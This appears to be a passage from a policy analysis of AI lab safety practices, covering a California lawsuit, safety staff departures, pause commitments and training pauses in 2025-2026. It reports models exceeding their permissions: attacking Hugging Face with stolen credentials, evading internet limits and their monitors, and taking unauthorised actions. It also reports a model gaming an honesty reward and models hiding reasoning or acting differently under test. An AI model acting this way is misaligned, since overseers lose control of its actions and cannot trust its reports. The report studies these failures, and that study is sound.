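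The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It seeks a court order to stop the alleged conduct, any profits from that conduct, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, as the company admitted to investigators, but told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

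That gap would not necessarily breach SB 53, which requires companies to report critical incidents to the state but not to publish every one. But it suggests that the public record of what happens during testing is incomplete, even at a company that publishes a lot. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

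California has announced no penalty under SB 53 so far.

### Whether the duties improved the documents

All three late cards in the table date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This fits the prediction that companies follow voluntary practices more reliably once they become compulsory.

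The law may not be the only reason safety documents improved. OpenAI published GPT-5's card at launch in August 2025, and Google issued its long Gemini 3 Pro report that November. By then, both companies had faced months of criticism and could also anticipate regulation.

There is less evidence that the contents improved. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, with its unmentioned changes, and the Fable 5 card that Simula criticised both came out after SB 53 took effect. The law makes it risky to publish nothing, but a summary is enough to comply. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

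*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, objects that the law sets no standard for the commitments, provides no way to verify them, and does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) is more favourable, describing the law as a first step that lets companies design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. But it too concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

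### Whether a missing document means a missing test

Companies whose cards were late or missing have usually said that they did the tests. Google said it had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. OpenAI's late card for deep research described safety testing before the first launch and more afterwards. Dan Hendrycks said that Grok 4 had been tested for dangerous capabilities. These accounts come from the companies or their advisers, but they are plausible. Developers want to know what their products can do, and running an automated test takes less effort than preparing the results for publication.

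OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that, apart from the biology evaluations, it did not rerun its safety evaluations on the Pro version because it considered the base version's results good enough. This is the clearest evidence of an omitted test, and outsiders could only have guessed at the omission if OpenAI had not published the card.

A late model card leaves more doubt than a company's admission that it skipped a test. If the results are undated, readers can't tell whether the company finished testing before launch or continued afterward. Google would not tell Fortune whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government testers, so without the card, the public also couldn't tell whether anyone outside the company had checked the model. When the law requires the report at release, the company has to finish at least the tests it reports by then.

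## Departures of safety staff and break-up of safety teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. In July 2026 it reorganised a fourth, Preparedness, which had tested its models for catastrophic dangers. Over the same period, several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom issued public warnings. Departures and reorganisations attract more attention than shortened tests, but they are harder to interpret, because people change jobs for many reasons and fast-growing companies often reorganise.

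| OpenAI team | Task | End | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | research on controlling AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | other research groups took it over |
| AGI Readiness | advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | October 2024 | members joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | promoting the company's stated mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | members joined other teams |
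| Preparedness | tests for catastrophic risks | end of July 2026 (disputed) | senior staff in existing teams took it over, by subject |

Of the four teams, only Preparedness was responsible for pre-release tests, so OpenAI could not have sped up a launch much by closing the other three.

### The promised fifth of computing power

OpenAI founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining researchers into other groups.

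When Leike publicly explained his resignation, he complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, and reporters later found that it had never received the one-fifth share it had been promised.

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would own later. The team received less than the promised amount, which would itself have been less than 7% of the total if OpenAI had tripled its capacity within a year.

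This is the clearest cut in the history of these teams, because OpenAI had named a figure. Time pressure is a plausible cause. Chips used for alignment research could not be used for the next product, and Leike resigned the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o after hurried tests. But even a company with no rivals might prefer products to research that could take years to produce benefits. The theory predicts the loss either way, since the research was voluntary, nobody could penalise OpenAI for neglecting it, and most of the benefit would have gone to people outside the company.

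OpenAI's closures of its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams had no obvious connection to a launch. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024, largely because he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI then moved his colleagues to other teams. Mission Alignment had only six or seven members when OpenAI dissolved it. The company called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

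### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

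The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The work continues, and apparently nobody lost a job. The accounts differ on whether a team still exists once a company has divided its work this way. That is partly a matter of naming, but it also depends on whether Jain has staff whose job is to compare results across the subjects, which OpenAI's statement does not make clear.

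OpenAI reorganised a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, when a company would normally want more central oversight. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. A stock market listing gives a company a reason to appear well organised and control its costs, but it doesn't create the same pressure to shorten testing as a rival's release does. So the reorganisation is weak evidence about time pressure, even if the newspaper's account is right.

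There is also some evidence that the new arrangement works. About two months later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its next Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), so the people running those tests could still stop a release. However, the company was under unusual scrutiny that autumn, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence of how it would act at other times.

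### What a central team is for

A central team can see risks that cross subjects. In the Hugging Face incident, a cybersecurity specialist would notice the hacking, which relied on stolen credentials, while an alignment specialist would notice that the agents had gone beyond what anyone wanted them to do. The danger came from the combination of the two. If four specialists each cover one subject, the six pairs of subjects may have no one assigned to them. Each specialist can then honestly report that the risk in their own subject is acceptable, even though the risk from the model as a whole is not.

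A separate safety team is also more independent, which is why Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favours one. A biology tester who joins a product team may answer to a manager whose success depends on the launch date. OpenAI has stated that its specialists report to the head of safety, which removes much of this worry if it describes daily practice. But their independence depends on who sets their priorities in the last week before a release, and OpenAI has not made that public.

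Teams also know things that nobody has written down. Someone who has tested the last four models knows which benchmark questions are faulty and which strange result from the last round nobody explained. A system card records the scores but little of this. When the testers leave or change teams, a successor may repeat an old mistake or wrongly assume that an earlier team checked something. OpenAI's Preparedness team had probably lost some of this knowledge before 2026. The company moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024, less than a year after announcing the team, and in December 2025 it was advertising for a new head.

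The companies' case for spreading safety staff across teams is stronger than critics usually admit. A central team that waits for a finished model works at the end of the schedule, so it loses the most time when a training run finishes late. Specialists who sit with the people training the model can find a problem months earlier, when it is easier to fix. They also make it harder for everyone else to treat safety as another department's job. The GAO's comparison of weapons programmes with commercial firms gives this some support, because testing worked best where product managers wanted the results for themselves.

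A company can place safety specialists in each team and also have a small central group that must approve the result. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could fill that central role. It evidently survived the reorganisation, since three former employees addressed a letter to it in October 2026. But the group reviews evidence that others collect, and if those people have less time or independence, a central review won't fully make up for that.

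### Reasons people gave for leaving

Leike's complaint concerned a particular resource and a particular promise. Most later departures are less specific.

Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not specify why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week over advertisements in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported. She feared that the company would come to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Her criticism, though serious, has little to do with how quickly OpenAI tests its models.

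Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) likens Coxon's prediction to that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who put the probability of extinction at around 50%, and points out that nobody can test such predictions. Coxon objected to the AI race itself, and someone who holds that view might resign even from a company that had never shortened an evaluation.

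### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's resignation is more informative because, in three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and failing to take the care he believed was needed (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)).

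Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argues that this method guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. The method is reasonable as long as every failure is small enough to learn from.

Robinson then argues that this condition no longer holds. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 summarizes his argument in detail in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that rapid progress carried a real risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the near future. Robinson reasons that if this is true, a company may get no second attempt and must get things nearly right the first time. He also describes a failure that occurred after OpenAI had strengthened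 its security in response to the Hugging Face incident. A model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which its designers had intended it to do.

Robinson wants AI companies to be run like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, partly because current ones may detect that they are being tested and disguise their behaviour. He says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, a claim OpenAI could easily refute if it were wrong.

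An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Reuters also quoted the company's statement that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had just cancelled a launch, which supports that claim. But the claim addresses only part of the criticism, because a company that stops when it sees a danger can still plan too little to notice the danger in time.

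Robinson's essay supports the view that launches crowd out care, and he was close to the last stage of a dozen of them. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI cut safety practices, because he compares the company with the nuclear industry rather than with its own practices in 2023, and OpenAI may never have had a nuclear engineer's habits. He also attributes the problem more to the company's culture than to any broken rule.

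Some readers were suspicious of Robinson's motives. One view on X was that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they held and sold, and most commenters on Hacker News were also sceptical of him. His defenders replied that people without savings rarely dare to criticise an employer, and that being rich enough to speak doesn't make a claim false. The defenders have the better argument, since his shares don't affect whether his claims about staff and procedures are true.

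Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign and helped to expose the practice. Others who left under this policy may have kept silent about cuts they had seen, so the growing number of outspoken departures since 2024 may partly reflect greater freedom to speak.

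### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time, as The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

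OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about how well anyone could monitor the Astra model.

The three described their firings differently. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT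 to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled, and no outside body is known to have examined either account. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depended on the type of information.

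Neither account describes OpenAI dismissing staff to save time. By OpenAI's account, the dismissals were a disciplinary matter, while the researchers' account implies that the harm would come later, as colleagues became afraid to speak frankly to outside evaluators. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. In an internal memo, OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, which include placing outside safety auditors inside the company. Whether OpenAI does this, and how much access it gives the auditors, will be better evidence than either side's statements.

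### When a departure counts as a cut

A resignation becomes a cut if the company leaves the post empty or lets the work lapse. The resignation alone isn't a cut, because it is the employee's decision.

None of these cases clearly shows a company removing safety staff because they slowed a launch, which would be the most direct connection to time pressure. OpenAI moved people to other teams when it closed their own, and the three dismissals are in dispute for other reasons. It is also easier for a company in a hurry to keep the team and give it less time or fewer chips.

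Some people left because the company had already cut something else. Leike is the best example, and William Saunders, who left OpenAI in early 2024 and later described rushed safety work, may be another. Treating Leike's resignation and the lack of computing power that led to it as two separate cuts would be double-counting. The resignation can still cause further losses, because a team with fewer experts will do less elicitation on the next model.

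Other departures are ordinary turnover. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to do more hands-on alignment research. He said that lack of support for such research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) still listed him that month among departing safety researchers, along with Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato and others. Leike also went to Anthropic. When researchers move to a rival, their former company loses their knowledge of its past tests, but they continue to work in the field.

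### Missing base rates

Telling an exodus from normal turnover requires knowing how many safety staff a company had, lost and hired, and the same figures for its other employees. The leading developers don't regularly publish these numbers.

The best available figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. If all 14 left in the first eight months of the year, turnover was far above normal. Annual turnover of 20% would have led to about four departures in that time, and 40% to about nine.

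Kokotajlo's estimate is rough, because he was a critic of the company and had already left when he gave it. It also excludes new recruits. People in a small group tend to leave together, especially when they lose their leaders. Still, even a somewhat smaller loss would have been abnormal. Something at OpenAI was driving these people out in 2024, and the most obvious candidate is the treatment Leike said his team received.

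Length of service is a poorer guide to whether staff keep leaving, because rapid hiring can also make long-serving employees rare. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). But a company that doubles in size every year grows more than elevenfold in that time, so at most 9% of its employees could have served that long even if nobody had ever quit.

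Press coverage adds another bias because it reports on researchers who resign with a warning but usually not on the people who replace them. Staff who share the leavers' worries but stay are also easy to overlook, although more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 asking for help to slow automated AI development.

The number of resignations also depends on the size of the safety team. At 20% annual turnover, a company with 200 safety staff would lose 40, and a company with 10 would lose two. Counting resignations could make the first company look much worse, though the only difference is that it hired more people to work on safety.

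xAI is hard to compare with the other companies, partly because it may have had few safety staff left to resign. In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that the company had almost no safety organisation left. Entrepreneur included xAI among the companies that prominent staff had left in the months before, but the two safety researchers whose reasons for leaving are best known from that period worked at Anthropic and OpenAI.

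Google DeepMind has a better record on hiring, at least early in the period. Its AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team almost doubled in about twenty months, while OpenAI was losing nearly half of the comparable group that Kokotajlo described. Google was under pressure from the same rivals, so competition alone doesn't explain OpenAI's losses. These figures come from the team's own post, which was meant partly to describe its achievements, and they predate the faster releases of 2025 and 2026.

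## Promises to pause, and the pauses that happened

Companies accused of shortening a test or publishing a system card late have usually denied rushing. They have been more open about weakening their commitments to pause, and some cited competition as a reason in the new policies. Yet the same companies have since held back models and interrupted training several times, mostly without a written rule requiring it.

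### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and tied each level to a degree of dangerous ability. Version 2.2, from May 2025, covered the case where a model in training needed the third level of security, ASL-3, before the company had put it in place: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If a finished model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide, even with temporary substitutes, the company would withdraw the model or, if the security was inadequate, delete the weights. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely.

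A footnote said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and GovAI points out that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. The broader exception had been in place for sixteen months when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

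| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | pause training or restrict the model | delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Less careful rivals | may lower its own safeguards | promises only what it expects to do whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | required at a later level | recommended to the whole industry |
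| AI that can replace an entry-level researcher | triggers a written case that the risks are acceptable | no longer a threshold |
| Reporting | reports on abilities and safeguards | a report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals |

The change affects stronger models. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for them to the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It did not lower the safeguards it already had.

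Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic led by ten weeks and the safety work took sixteen, the promise would lapse before the tenth week, with more than six weeks of work left.

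The other promise is that if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases. It described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. Anthropic may sincerely mean this, but it would be hard to show that the company had broken the promise.

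Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic gave three more reasons in a separate explanation. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, since a model could pass most quick biology tests without anyone knowing whether it was dangerous. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, given that a RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

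GovAI reports that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The timing suggests that this incentive was real. Nineteen days before the rewrite, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it could place below the entry-level researcher threshold only by relying largely on a staff survey. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold, which was fair given its ambiguity, but the new one was much higher and came just as Anthropic's models reached the old one.

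GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they thought the old commitment had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, and considers this explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

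The change was a cut by the definition used here, because Anthropic dropped something it had promised. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul about intolerable risks, although signatories could change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had made its safeguards conditional on rivals' conduct ten months earlier, in its April 2025 framework. It reasoned that if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, this could raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The provision drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025), but it is narrower than the exception in Anthropic's old footnote because it applies only if the rival has already released such a system and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival.

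Another passage in the framework could matter more often, because it applies to ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are good enough, it also considers which comparable models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them.

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

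OpenAI kept a rule requiring it to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. The halt lasts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defines.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", some by citing conditions that depend on competitors. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before that summer's training pauses.

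The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which are judgements, than for the finding about wording, which anyone can check against the policies. Anthropic's policies clearly support that finding. OpenAI's partly support it, because OpenAI made its safeguards conditional but kept the rule about Critical models.

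The case against the other two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, is less detailed. The Future of Life Institute tells Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and complains that it is unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It makes no similar recommendation to Meta, and its summary doesn't quote the clauses that either company changed. Both companies improved other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta's describes in more detail how it identifies risks.

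One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies' policies don't go that far. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead.

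### When labs stopped or waited

| Company and action | Trigger | Length | Cost | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays an open-weight model, July 2025 | wish for more tests before an irreversible step | about three weeks | probably small, since the model was free | tests yes, delay no |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public, April 2026 | skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | about two months | public sales of its best model | no |
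| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments, April 2026 | checks fell behind production | about a month | staff time, no figure given | no rule cited |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | attack on Hugging Face and early results for Astra | two weeks, longer for its largest run | "great cost and delays", no figure given | in part |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests, summer 2026 | unauthorised actions by its models | several weeks for some training | no figure given | no rule cited |

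In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Days before the planned launch, Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that it could not take back the weights once they were public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. OpenAI's framework required it to assess a frontier model before release but set no minimum time for the assessment.

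Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview was more expensive. The company announced its most capable model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a closed group of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks without human guidance. In June, Anthropic released to the public a successor with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5.

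Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold its best model from general release. Version 3.0 had removed even the old policy's references to cyber operations, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model six weeks later. Restricting a release is a smaller sacrifice than a pause, however, and Anthropic kept using the model in its own work and gave selected customers access.

The other stops that spring were internal, and Anthropic described them only later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, and to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the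 tasks.

By April, Anthropic's staff were producing practice tasks and environments faster than the company could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Separately, to improve its defences against hackers, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

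This is unusually direct evidence that a safety check fell behind development and that a company slowed part of its work to let the check catch up. But Anthropic interrupted only its engineers' work, not its launches. It released Claude Opus 4.7 that April, after a safety assessment that it admitted was hurried, and Opus 4.8 in May.

### The pauses of summer 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. When OpenAI moved work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment research first.

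The second reason was Astra's early results. On 7 August, the day after reaching the conclusion internally, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model within days.

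On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. UK AISI then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted without permission on the live internet during a test. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Some of the high-risk training environments were still paused at the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

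Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. This was a sensible precaution because the incidents had happened during such tests, but the safety pause temporarily reduced outside scrutiny. Anthropic resumed the tests after asking its partners to isolate the models better and monitor them in real time.

### Whether labs drop the promise before the practice

These dates fit the suggestion that labs give up binding promises sooner than they give up pausing. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 but stopped or held back work at least three times in the next six months. OpenAI made its safeguards conditional in April 2025, but delayed a model that July and paused training in 2026. Of the five actions in the table, only the slowdown of Astra was clearly based on a written rule about stopping.

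A company has a simple reason to behave this way. A binding promise to pause commits it to wait for as long as the safety work takes, whatever its rivals do. If it pauses voluntarily, it can decide how long to wait and resume when a rival gets close.

The longest of these stops, however, lasted only about two months, and in each case the company knew roughly what it had to fix. A pause commitment would matter most if the necessary safeguards did not exist yet, as with the level of security that RAND considered out of reach, because the pause could then last for years. Stopping for two weeks to improve a monitoring system is weak evidence that a company would accept a pause that long.

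The Astra case is the best test of a written rule. The rule led OpenAI to act on a suspicion, nearly four weeks before the company was confident that the model had reached the Critical level. But some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements, although the framework prescribes a "halt" for Critical models. OpenAI could reply that it had only preliminary evidence in August. The slowdown also did little for outside testers, who still ran short of time with Astra.

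The public record may also make the companies look more careful than they were. A lab has good reason to announce a pause, but it won't announce that its staff asked for one and its leaders refused. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Anthropic disclosed its February and April stops in a post about its response to the July incidents, when it had a reason to show that it had been careful all along.

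### Incidents or foresight

Sceptics reply that the labs stopped because they had been caught out in public. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer's pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

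The sceptics are mostly right about the summer of 2026. Anthropic paused training after its own incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons. But they are wrong about the delay of the open-weight model, the restrictions on Mythos Preview and the April freeze, which came earlier and followed no public disaster. In each case, the company acted on a test result, a problem in training or a general worry.

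When labs foresaw a risk, they postponed a release, restricted one or repaired a process, but both companies interrupted training on their newest models for weeks only after an incident. Anthropic also failed to foresee the danger that materialised. It wrote that its spring security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where its July incidents occurred.

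A pause may also be easier when a rival is slowing down too, as Austin's model of deadlines implies. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the same few weeks of summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. The timing may have been luck rather than coordination, since Anthropic did not disclose its pause until 31 August.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

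On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, Nolan reported. Some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the August pauses.

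Pachocki went further in a September essay, described in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the companies' safety frameworks. But he also thought the need to build defensive systems was the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn called this reasoning circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

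The Future of Life Institute had already noticed that such statements were highly conditional. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, but wanted it to take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Neither company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause.

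A company that makes this kind of appeal gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Even so, the appeal is good evidence of how the labs see the problem, because it matches the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own commitment. GovAI had concluded in its review of version 3.0 that if Anthropic believed one company could not safely stop alone, it should campaign harder for rules that would stop everyone.

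Amodei did so that autumn. After calling for a slowdown in September, he proposed legislation in November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

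One of Amodei's proposals shows that he would accept much more restraint if the rules also bound his rivals. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. When Anthropic acted alone with Mythos Preview that spring, it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours.

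## Deadlines and emergencies outside AI

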